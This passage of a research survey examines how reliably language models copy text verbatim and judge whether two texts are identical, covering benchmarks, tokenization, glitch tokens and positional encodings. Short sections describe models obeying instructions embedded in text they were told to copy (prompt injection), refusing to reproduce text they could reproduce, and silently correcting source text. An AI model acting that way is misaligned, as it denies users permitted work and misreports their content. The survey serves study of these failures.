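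An answer is marked wrong if any clause contains a mistake. A sample item asks for four clauses. If every item did, and errors were independent, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 56% would mean it got about 87% of clauses right.

The reference answers can also penalise sensible behaviour. In the same sample item, the reference answer for one clause has a document number in the middle of a sentence, apparently left over from a page break in the original file. A model that removed the number would fail the test, even though its clause would be cleaner.

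Fine-tuning on 658 contract examples raised the three open models' average score from 13.7% to 95.0%. Such a small training set probably taught the models which text to select and how to format it, more than how to copy. Qwen3-4B's results support this interpretation. Its score on contracts rose from 5.7% to 90.1%, but its score on random keys, where there is little to select or format, hardly changed after training on 2,250 examples. But the two larger models improved a lot on the keys, so fine-tuning may help with copying itself if the model is large enough.

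In the article task, the model receives part of a scientific paper and has to return a passage that gives a particular detail, such as the sequencing procedure. The instruction quotes the beginning of the passage but doesn't specify where it ends, so some apparent copying errors may be reasonable disagreements about how much to include.

At least one reference answer is also wrong. The source sentence in a printed example ends with the citation marker [33], but the reference answer omits it, so a model that copied the sentence exactly would fail. If this flaw is common, it would help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than two much weaker models. It would also mean that part of the gain from fine-tuning came from learning to leave out citations.

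The code task has clearer boundaries. The model explains a block of Python and then quotes it, from a given first line to the matching closing bracket. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97.4% and Ministral-8B 96.1%, even without fine-tuning. But the scoring ignores blank lines and uniform shifts in indentation, so a strict file-editing tool would reject some quotations that passed.

The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the choice of model. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the instruction for articles but kept the passages to copy the same, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 77.2% to 55.9%. On code, its scores ranged from 71.2% to 89.5% across four versions of the prompt. Random sampling changed its scores on the three practical tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points.

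The Qwen models that Veitsman and colleagues tested copied passages from research papers perfectly but could not list commit hashes in either order, so instructions may also explain this failure.

### Long lists of decimals in code

Haque and colleagues found the worst failures. They gave their lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals to 11 open models with 3 to 236 billion parameters. One version of the prompt asked only for the numbers as variables, and another also asked for code to add them up. Each model tried each combination of prompt and length 100 times.

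About 41% of the attempts with 100 numbers included every number correctly, but none of the 4,400 attempts with 300 or 500 numbers did. On average, the code contained 63% of the numbers from lists of 100, 16% from lists of 300 and 7% from lists of 500.

The models behind these averages performed very differently. The table shows how often each model included all 100 numbers, and how many numbers from the longer lists it included in its best attempt.

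| Model | All 100 correct | Best attempt, out of 300 | Best attempt, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 269 | 271 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 265 | 259 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.5% | 150 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 94.5% | 121 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 144 | 135 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0% | 238 | 54 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0% | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0% | 56 | 60 |
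| CodeGemma 7B | 0% | 34 | 22 |
| Codestral 22B | 0% | 15 | 59 |

For six of the models, the best attempts at copying 300 and 500 values contained nearly the same number of values. The larger gpt-oss model, for instance, produced at most 269 of 300 and 271 of 500. A fixed limit on output length would produce this pattern, but occasional copying errors would not. Haque and colleagues also suspected a limit, but did not analyse the raw outputs or report the limits.

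A token limit could even affect the lists of 100. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen3-Coder never included more than 62 numbers from a longer list, so they may have reached the limit before the hundredth number. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to really be so much better at copying than a model with 236 billion. Tokenizers may contribute to the difference, since a model that uses a separate token for each digit reaches a token limit sooner.

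An output limit doesn't explain the attempts in which the code contained none of the numbers, because a truncated list would still include the first few. This happened in 45% of the attempts with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500. Haque and colleagues attribute it to models losing track of the task. They don't report limits on input length either, so the software may instead have cut off part of the prompt before the model read it.

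The results for 100 numbers are therefore more reliable evidence about copying, at least for models that sometimes completed the list. Llama 3.3 70B included 99.7% of the numbers on average, but a third of its scripts were missing at least one.

### What the errors look like

Copying errors can occur inside a passage or at its end. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a model wrote a lowercase p instead of a capital P in one random key but copied the characters around it correctly.

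When a model overruns a passage in a document, it keeps copying into the next sentence or clause, so all its output comes from the source but some of it doesn't belong in the answer.

Truncation is the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that had to quote a full procedure for introducing DNA into cells but stopped after the first sentence, leaving out the next one about the control cells. The sentence it quoted was accurate, so a reader would need the original to notice the omission.

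Some copying errors are easier to detect than others. Overruns and truncations change the length of the text, so counting characters or list entries can reveal them. Counting won't reveal a substitution that preserves length, such as a wrong letter, or one altered digit in a script with the correct number of variables.

### How test conditions affect the scores

Tokenizers make it hard to compare models on repetitive text. Guo and colleagues give the example of 300 b's, which one OpenAI tokenizer turns into 75 identical tokens of four letters each. The model then has to count to 75 instead of 300, and each extra token adds four letters. A run of 301 b's needs a different token at the end, which helps indicate where to stop. Wen and colleagues adapted their recursive strings to each tokenizer, whereas Guo and colleagues used the same letters for every model. Using the same letters is closer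 to ordinary use, but it mixes differences in copying with differences in tokenization.

Scoring rules also differ. Guo and colleagues remove quotation marks and similar additions from an answer. If the answer has several lines of letters, they score the line closest in length to the source, which favours the model. For strings of a's and b's, Wen and colleagues collect every a and b in the reply, so an introductory word such as "answer" would add an a and make a perfect copy count as a failure, although the prompts told the models to output nothing else.

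Most of the frontier results come from models that did little or no reasoning before they answered. Wen and colleagues set Gemini to low reasoning and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, but they report no reasoning setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude. Guo and colleagues also turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen, but tested GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with medium reasoning, and Gemini with low and medium reasoning. Reasoning lets a model count the items or check a draft, but the draft is itself a copy and may contain errors.

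In all five studies, the models had to write out the copy themselves. A model with a code interpreter could instead save the text to a file and copy it with a command, which would work equally well for a random key and a page of zeros. But if the text exists only in the model's context, the model first has to retype it into the command, and it can make the same errors there.

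## Does the meaning or familiarity of a text change how well it is copied?

Models copy a text less reliably where its wording is unfamiliar. Ordinary prose is easy to copy because the copying heads and the rest of the network usually favour the same next token. At a misspelling or an unexpected word, they favour different tokens, and the model sometimes writes the familiar one instead of the one in the source.

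As a simplified example, suppose the source contains "prios", a misspelling of "priors", and the copying heads add 10 points to the score of "prios". Softmax turns a lead of *d* points into odds of *e*ᵈ to 1. If the rest of the network scores "priors" 3 points higher than "prios", "prios" leads by 7, and random sampling picks "priors" about once in 1,100 attempts. If the rest of the network scores "priors" 9 points higher, "prios" leads by 1, and sampling picks "priors" 27% of the time. If that difference is more than 10 points, "priors" is chosen even when the program always takes the highest-scoring token.

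On this account, a misspelled word can be harder to copy than a random string, because the model may predict the correct spelling instead. Almost any character could come next in a private key, so it's rare for a particular wrong character to be especially likely. DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 248 of 250 random keys, but that doesn't show that it would preserve typing errors equally well.

### Text with mistakes

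*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One task, Resisting Correction, has 7,344 examples. Each prompt tells the model to repeat its input, gives a few correct repetitions, and then presents a sentence with something odd in it, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The model has to give "prios" a higher probability than "priors".

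Small models usually passed, and larger ones failed more often. In a few model families, the largest versions partly recovered, but only DeepMind's Chinchilla did better at its largest size than at its smallest. Performance fell more steeply with size in models that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained further on human preferences, although that training is meant to make models follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues also show GPT-4 correcting a spelling error it should have repeated.

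The small models' success suggests that the larger ones also had the ability to copy. McKenzie and colleagues propose that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. But their test only compares the probabilities of two words at a single point, so a random guess is right half the time, and it doesn't measure how often a complete copy would contain a correction.

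*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports results on the same 11 tasks for Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. Larger PaLM models still did worse on four of the tasks, but one worked example in the prompt was enough to stop or reverse the decline on all four.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) repeated Resisting Correction with Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and varied how long the models reasoned before answering. All three did better with more reasoning, so they must have made some mistakes with the least. People often run models with the least reasoning on tasks as simple as copying.

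*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes how small models that transcribe images of documents rewrite altered words. When the prompt warned of typos and forbade corrections, extra word errors on scrambled text fell from 2.04% to 1.07% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48% to 1.04% for Qwen3.5-4B. Reductions for other kinds of alteration were mostly about a third.

An instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks, so at least a third of these errors came from a tendency to correct the text. The rest could come from the same tendency or from inability, and some may be misreadings of the image, which can't happen when the source is text. The warning also raised the word error rate on unaltered documents, from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.25% to 0.34% for Qwen3.5-4B.

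Silent correction is easy to miss in an average score because most texts contain few mistakes. Suppose a model copies ordinary tokens with 99.999% accuracy but preserves only 98% of typos. On a page of 1,000 tokens with five typos, its accuracy per token is about 99.99%, but about 10% of its copies contain a corrected typo, while only 1% contain any other error.

### Famous passages with a word changed

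Some of the odd sentences in Resisting Correction are famous quotations with one word changed. These are a hard test because the model may have memorized the original. The published scores combine these sentences with ones that contain typos or grammatical errors, so they don't show which kind is harder to copy.

Another winning task, Memo Trap, isolates the effect of memory. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose "heavy" over "fonder". Across 936 such examples, accuracy in most model families fell steadily as the models grew. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

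Memo Trap is only indirect evidence about copying. The required word appears in the instruction rather than in a source text, so the model has to work out where it goes. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that the scoring would count it as a failure if a model started with "fonder" but ended with "heavy" a few words later.

When Gema and colleagues repeated this task, o3 and o4-mini improved with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning on than off, and reasoning for longer made no further difference. So, at least in Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning doesn't reliably stop the model from falling back on a memorised phrase.

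*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a more general reason to expect such errors. It predicts that, because language models learn to predict text, the probability of the correct answer will affect their accuracy even on tasks with a fixed rule and a single right answer. It predicts a smaller effect for the probability of the input. A copying task can't separate the two effects, because the input and the correct output are the same text.

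A cipher can separate the effect of meaning from that of familiarity, since an encoded message looks like nonsense whatever it means. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. Copying should suffer much less when the text is unlikely, because an induction head retrieves each answer token directly. Decoding requires the model to work out every letter, so it has weaker evidence for an unlikely answer.

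Recent models still memorise text that can compete with what they are asked to copy. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested whether nine models could continue well-known riddles word for word after seeing the first 40%. Six completed "I have cities, but no houses" almost verbatim. If a user asked one of these six to copy a version with a changed ending, the original ending would compete strongly with the new one. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show how often a model would write the original ending instead.

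### Tokens that rarely occurred in training

Some strings are hard to copy because one of their tokens rarely appeared in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains how this happens. Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, usually from a smaller collection of text. A string that appears many times in that collection can get its own token, even if it appears in only one file. For example, one file that demonstrated long variable names in Java produced several tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a family of code models. If the model's training data contain few or no examples of the string, the model never learns what the token stands for. The best known of these "glitch tokens" is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space.

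Such a token is hard to copy because the model has trouble both reading and writing it. A copying head may attend to the right position, but the description it fetches consists of numbers that training barely adjusted. But training does lower the score of any token that is never the right next token, so the model has in effect learned not to write it.

Land and Bartolo tested suspicious tokens with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. By this strict standard, 0.1% to 1% of a typical vocabulary was under-trained. The larger Llama 3 model did only a little better, with 462 confirmed under-trained tokens at 70 billion parameters compared with 556 at 8 billion.

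Earlier commercial models had the same problem. A software developer's blog post (Willison, 2023) reports that GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when told to repeat it. Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of their test strings. A later post (Willison, 2025) reports that in similar tests, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

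The problem persists in open models from 2026. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, one at a time. The failure rate ranged from 6.8% of tokens for Qwen3.8-27B to 9.6% for Mistral-7B, an older model.

These shares are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, partly because Tang and colleagues use a different standard. They count any output that isn't identical byte for byte as a failure, even if it has only lost a leading space. They also include tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo leave out. Some failures may be the model silently correcting the text. For example, the Qwen vocabulary has a token for "rastructure", which looks like a damaged "infrastructure".

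Tang and colleagues then put glitch tokens into natural sentences of 15 to 25 tokens and asked five of the models to copy the sentences. Some of these glitch tokens were strings that the models could repeat but not spell or measure. The table shows the share of sentences copied exactly, first with the normal tokenization and then after the researchers replaced glitch tokens, where possible, with other tokens that spell the same characters.

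| Model | Normal tokens | Replacement tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.2% | 74.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39.5% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.7% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 33.3% | 59.0% |

When only the encoding changed, and the text and its meaning stayed the same, accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points in every model. This is good evidence of inability, because a model that was unwilling to repeat a sentence should have remained unwilling.

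Glitch tokens occasionally appear in ordinary text. Averaged over the ten models, 1.9% of questions in four standard benchmarks contained one. In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the figure was 7.6%, so people are more likely to run into them when they have models copy code.

It is less clear how much this affects the most capable commercial models. Tang and colleagues name GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as examples, but their evidence is weak. For GPT-6, they cite a user's report of endless repetition. For Opus 5, they cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post about prompts that refer to a text without including it. The model made up the missing text, which is a different fault from failing to copy a rare token.

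Occasionally the tokenizer loses part of the text before the network can process it. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for one of the bytes that can occur in valid text and replaces that byte with its end-of-text marker, so the network cannot recover it, however well it copies. Land and Bartolo also found a Chinese character that seems to make GPT-4o produce an end marker, which would cut a copy short.

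### Text that contains instructions

A model that can copy a sentence may instead carry out a command in it. Another Inverse Scaling Prize task tests this with 1,000 examples. Each prompt contains an instruction to repeat or capitalise a series of sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. The last sentence is itself a request, such as one for the names of the Seven Dwarfs. The correct response is to repeat or capitalise that request without answering it.

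McKenzie and colleagues measured how much probability models gave to the correct continuation. The smallest models did badly because they couldn't follow the pattern of the examples. Somewhat larger models did well, but the largest did worse. McKenzie and colleagues infer that the largest models had become good enough at following instructions that they followed the wrong ones. Some of the worst results came from large models that developers had trained further to be helpful. The measure doesn't show how often a model would have obeyed the wrong instructions, since the correct continuation can become much less probable and still be the most likely one.

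Developers now train models to resist instructions hidden in documents and web pages, an attack known as prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and pointed to tests in its system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Better resistance to prompt injection should make models less likely to obey an instruction they were asked to copy, but it doesn't ensure an exact copy. Prompt injection tests measure whether the model carries out the hidden instruction. A model that left the suspicious sentence out of its copy, or replaced it with a warning, would pass such a test without copying the text exactly.

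### Refusals

Models sometimes refuse to reproduce a text that they are able to reproduce. In the riddle test, GPT-5.4 refused 4 of the 30 items but complied with all four on the first retry with the same requests. The test asked for recitation from memory, so the refusal rate could be quite different for text that is already in the prompt.

A model's statement that it can't repeat something is poor evidence of whether it can. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, categorized the ways models fail to repeat glitch tokens. The models sometimes misspelled the string, sometimes wrote an unrelated word or random characters, and sometimes replied that they couldn't do the task. These refusals came mainly from more advanced models such as GPT-4, and Li et al. attribute them to alignment training. Those models did have trouble with the tokens, whereas GPT-5.4 could complete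 the riddles it had refused. A refusal is visible to a user or a program that checks the output, unlike a corrected typo in an otherwise perfect copy.

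## Can a model tell whether two texts are identical?

A two-layer transformer can compare two texts exactly if it can match each token in one to the corresponding token in the other. Matching the tokens is the hard part, as it is in copying. Most evidence about large models comes from related tasks, such as listing the lines missing from an edited document. Models from early 2025 often did badly on these tasks.

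### Comparing token by token

Suppose a model reads 0110, then a separator, then 0100, and has to decide whether the strings match. It could do this in three steps:

1. Each token of the second string looks up the token in the same place in the first string. The four lookups fetch 0, 1, 1 and 0.
2. Each position compares the fetched token with its own and records a 1 if they differ. Only the third pair differs, so the marks are 0, 0, 1, 0.
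3. The last position averages the marks. Here the average is 1/4, and any result above zero means that the strings are different.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* that a two-layer transformer can tell whether two texts are identical. For each token, the first layer looks up the token at the same position in the other text and marks whether the two match. The second layer averages these marks. The model can be small, because its width and numerical precision only need to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

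The proof fixes the length of the input, so each token's counterpart is always the same distance back. A deployed model has to compute that distance for every new pair of texts, and the same problem makes position-based copying difficult.

Insertions make alignment harder. If the texts are 4 7 9 2 5 and 4 7 1 9 2 5, a comparison by position correctly finds that they differ, but it shows a mismatch at every position from the third onwards, even though the only change is an inserted 1. To report the real difference, the model has to realign the texts after the insertion, perhaps by matching context as an induction head does. A substitution can cause the same problem, because changing one letter may make the tokenizer split a word into more tokens and shift everything after it.

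Repetitive text causes the opposite problem. If one text is eight 7s and the other is nine, the first eight comparisons all match, so a model can tell the texts apart only by their length.

Small error rates matter as much here as in copying, because one false mark makes identical texts look different. The model could avoid these false alarms by ignoring single marks, but it would then miss a real difference when two texts differ in only one place.

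### Why one layer or a fixed memory is not enough

Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that one-layer transformers and recurrent models must grow in proportion to the length of the texts they compare. A recurrent model has to keep the whole first text in its state, as it does when copying. In a one-layer transformer, the last position collects information from all the tokens before any token has been matched with its counterpart in the other text.

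These limits apply only when the texts are long compared with the model's size. For a recurrent model whose state has 128 numbers of 64 bits each, the limit starts at about 8,000 symbols.

Like the argument about Alice and Bob, the proofs count the bits that two people would have to exchange. This method can't produce such a limit for two layers, because some small two-layer transformers can test equality.

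Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained small models to compare strings, and had trouble designing a fair test. In one version, the unequal pairs were two unrelated random binary strings. Such strings differ at about half their positions, so a model can nearly always tell them apart by comparing the first few symbols. In another version, the unequal pairs differed in exactly one symbol. Replacing a 9 with a 2 changes how many 9s and 2s there are, so a model can succeed by counting symbols and ignoring their order. Swapping two different symbols within the string would have prevented this by keeping the counts the same.

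Transformers were almost perfect on both versions, on inputs of up to 400 symbols counting both strings. They could have used the shortcuts, so this doesn't show that they compared the strings token by token. The researchers therefore added a version in which the model had to predict each symbol of the second string, which amounts to copying the first. Narrow transformers were almost perfect at this on inputs of up to 800 symbols, while equally narrow state-space models did no better than chance beyond 400. One of the state-space designs succeeded when the researchers made it wider. All test inputs were within the range of lengths used in training.

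### What lower precision does to comparison

Developers often quantize a model, or round its numbers to fewer bits, to save memory and time. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) proved that a single bit of precision can determine whether a one-layer transformer can test equality. They constructed a transformer that can compare two strings of 2*p* − 1 bits each using *p* bits of precision, and showed that no transformer of the same kind can do this with *p* − 1 bits.

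When *p* = 8, the strings are 15 bits long. Attention computes its weighted average as a fraction, with the sum of the weighted values as the numerator and the sum of the weights as the denominator. The model in the proof has one head that outputs one number, so the first string can affect the answer only through its contributions to these two sums. With 7 bits each, the contributions can carry only 14 bits, one fewer than the string contains. With 8 bits each, the construction uses the numerator to compare the first halves of the strings and the denominator to compare the second halves.

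The exact threshold depends on a special setup. The first string, read as a binary number, must never be larger than the second, and the input repeats some bits and adds padding. The limit is also much higher for a layer of realistic size. With *H* heads that each output *d* numbers, the capacity is:

*H* × (*d* + 1) × *p* bits

For 32 heads with 128 numbers each, at 8-bit precision, this comes to about 33,000 bits.

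The theorem doesn't cover deeper models. With a second layer, the last position can collect the results of comparisons made at earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to receive the first string itself. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that a similar result for several layers "remains elusive" because nobody has the mathematical tools to prove such limits.

They also trained one-layer models with two heads to compare strings, then rounded the models' numbers. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs. Guessing would score 50%.

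| Length of each string | 12-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.99% | 100% | 86.5% | 72.4% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 64.6% |
| 50 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 94.2% | 71.2% | 58.7% |

Accuracy falls at low precision, but not at the limit given by the formula. At 8-bit precision, these models have a capacity of 80 bits, yet they scored 94% on 100-bit strings. This is possible because the proof only rules out being right about every pair. At 4-bit precision, the capacity is 40 bits, yet the models scored only 72% on 15-bit strings, so some of the loss must come from rounding weights that worked at full precision. Further training that took the rounding into account raised this score only to 78%. Results also varied widely from run to run.

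Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why quantized models lose accuracy on GLUE, a collection of language tests. This argument is weak because those tests are about meaning and the models tested on them have many layers.

### Does distance between the texts matter?

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what transformers can't compute, treats distance itself as an obstacle. It describes two identical binary strings separated by a long stretch of filler, and argues that information about the first string has to travel through hundreds or thousands of filler tokens and becomes diluted on the way.

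This describes a recurrent model well, but not a transformer with full attention. Attention connects any two positions directly, so information doesn't have to pass through the filler. At each position in the second string, the model also needs to fetch only one token from the first, so no single position has to carry the whole first string.

Filler adds tokens that take some attention away from the correct one, but the effect is small. If *N* other tokens all have the same score, the correct token gets three quarters of the attention when its score is higher than theirs by the natural logarithm of 3*N*. That lead is about 8 points for 1,000 other tokens and about 15, less than twice as much, for a million.

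A particular model can still do worse when the two texts are far apart. ALiBi penalises attention to distant tokens, a short attention window excludes them, and training may not have included gaps that long. Yuan and colleagues cite Bhattamishra and colleagues as evidence that this happens in practice, but those experiments placed only a separator between the strings, and the transformers did well.

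### When different texts look almost the same inside the model

A model predicts its next token from the final layer's representation of the last token it has read. If two prompts lead to the same final representation, the model must respond to both in the same way. To judge correctly whether two texts are identical, it must therefore represent a prompt with two identical texts differently from a prompt where the second text has one changed letter.

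Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that some different prompts produce almost the same representation, an effect they call representational collapse. Suppose one prompt ends in a long run of 1s and another is identical except for one more 1 at the end. As the run grows, the two final representations become arbitrarily close, until rounding removes the remaining difference. Rounding makes some models lose count of a long run in a similar way.

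In Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the difference between the two texts' representations was close to the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct. The difference shrank much more slowly when the digits were random.

In another test, Gemini 1.5 had to give the last digit of a run of 1s followed by a single 0. It began to answer 1 at about 300 digits, but did much better when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be 1. The information about the 0 must therefore still have been available, so complete collapse can't explain those errors.

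The theorem assumes that information about position fades to nothing with distance. Barbero and colleagues give RoPE as an example of an encoding that behaves this way, but this is doubtful because RoPE's rotations keep changing however far apart two tokens are.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that, for almost every setting of the weights, different prompts always produce different final representations. They then compared the representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two the same. They also reconstructed 20-token prompts perfectly from the internal states of a small GPT-2 model.

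The two results are compatible. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues uses exact arithmetic and shows only that the difference is not zero, so rounding could still erase it. Their 100,000 prompts came from web pages, encyclopedia articles and code, which rarely include two long runs that differ by one token.

In practice, rounding a model's internal states can give different texts the same representation. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no identical representations at full precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced some, mostly in the deeper layers. The representations of the prompts hardest to tell apart also came closer together as the prompts got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical representations in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights doesn't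 make the internal states coarser, so it doesn't merge neighbouring values the way rounding the states can.

Even where two representations differ measurably, training may not have produced weights that turn the difference into the right answer.

### Finding what is missing

Listing the differences between two texts is harder than deciding whether there are any. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 items included poems, lists of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. Each original and its copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

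The researchers scored answers by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were really missing. A model can't get a high score by repeating the whole original. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, both with reasoning turned on. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3%, and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, scored 14.7%. Claude scored 96% on lists of numbers but only 40% on code changes, though no model did better on code.

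Reasoning raised Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6%, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per item. Fu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models look for gaps by writing the document out again. If so, copying errors could make the comparison wrong.

Three of the models were much better at finding added lines than removed ones, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes when lines were added. Fu and colleagues propose that attention can find a line that is present but not one that is absent, because a gap has no token and therefore no key to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had removed a line. The table shows the F1 scores without and with this marker.

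| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% → 87.4% | 91.4% → 97.7% | 35.7% → 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% → 50.4% | 45.0% → 59.2% | 31.3% → 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% → 60.7% | 58.7% → 78.9% | 29.0% → 46.8% |

These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it. The marker gives attention something to find, but it also shows where each gap is, so the model no longer has to align the two texts and only needs to copy the missing line. Even without the marker, a gap leaves some trace, because the line after it now follows a different line than it did in the original.

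The comparison with added lines is also less fair than it looks, because those lines came from a Harry Potter dataset. A model could spot them in a poem or a piece of code without comparing it with the original.

Models also tended to score lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that several missing lines in a row are easier to list because the model can copy them as one block. The scoring may also contribute, since one wrongly listed line lowers the score more when there are few correct ones. Either way, an average over documents with many gaps could overstate how well a model finds a single missing line.

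These scores come from models released by mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes still had trouble with omissions. Marking the gaps can't help a real judge, because whoever places the markers must already know what is missing. In an automated search for a better prompt, the winning version told the judge to go through the expected items one by one, which replaces the search for something absent with a series of checks for something present.

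### Similar is not the same as identical

AI judges often score how similar two documents are. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested seven models on pairs of documents, up to 19 sentences long, that differed in only one sentence. They changed that sentence by adding a negation, swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, then asked the models for a similarity score from 0 to 100.

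Scores rose as the documents got longer, because the changed sentence became a smaller part of the whole. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently gave almost perfect scores to 19-sentence documents whose middle sentence had been negated. Every model penalised negations most and swaps of "and" and "or" least, although swapping those words can change who has to do what under a contract. Two models, GPT-4o and Gemma 4, also took off up to 5 or 6 points more, on average, when the change came in the first half of the document.

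The models may have noticed the changes. The prompt asked about similarity of meaning, so a model could notice an added "not" and still reasonably score the documents at 97. Either way, a high similarity score is poor evidence that two texts are identical. Aksoy and colleagues included no unchanged pairs, so their results don't show whether any cut-off would separate identical documents from nearly identical ones.

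A test that includes both identical and different pairs needs to report the errors on each kind separately. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested models on a related question, whether two programs do the same thing. Every model leaned towards one answer, either accepting programs that differed or rejecting programs that were equivalent. If half the pairs of texts in a test are identical, a model that always answers "identical" gets 50% right without comparing anything, but it would miss every error when used to check copies.

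## What makes exact copying more reliable?

Developers can make a model copy more accurately by changing how it represents position, training it on copying, or correcting its choice of tokens as it writes. Only ordinary software can guarantee that every character is right, so the model can instead specify which text to copy and have a program copy it.

### Giving each token a row and a column

Position-based copying is hard for most transformers because the distance back to the next token to copy depends on the length of the source. Wen and colleagues designed 2D-RoPE to make this distance constant. It treats a text as a grid. Each line break starts a new row, and a token's column is its place within the row.

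In this example, the source is on one line and the copy is on the next. The model has copied two tokens so far.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Row 1 | Output | : | 7 | 7 | | |

The model's latest token is in column 3. The next token to copy, the 9, is one row up and one column to the right. The same step finds the next token at every point in the copy, however long the source is. In a single line of text, the 9 is six positions back, and it would be further back if the source were longer.

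Ordinary RoPE rotates queries and keys according to a single position number. 2D-RoPE splits each query and key in half, then rotates one half by the row number and the other by the column number. A head can therefore learn to attend to the token a fixed step away on the grid. In the proof that one layer is enough, every token has the same query and key before rotation, so the text has no effect on where the model attends. The formal model can output only 0 or 1, so the proof doesn't cover stopping. In the example, though, the same step from the last copied token leads to the line break that ends the source, and a trained model could use that as a signal to stop.

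Wen and colleagues trained small models on binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols. With 2D-RoPE, one-layer models copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the training length, and 12-layer models did so at up to 100 times that length. These results are averages over eight training runs, with ten test strings per run in each range of lengths. Wen and colleagues don't explain why the deeper models extrapolated less far. Extra layers may let training find other methods that work only on short strings.

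The advantage remained in language models pretrained on web text. The researchers fine-tuned these models, which had 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 200,000 unbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table shows exact match for the largest models. The hybrid alternates between RoPE and 2D-RoPE from layer to layer.

| Positional encoding | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 symbols | 4,000 symbols | 8,000 symbols |
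|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 73.6% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

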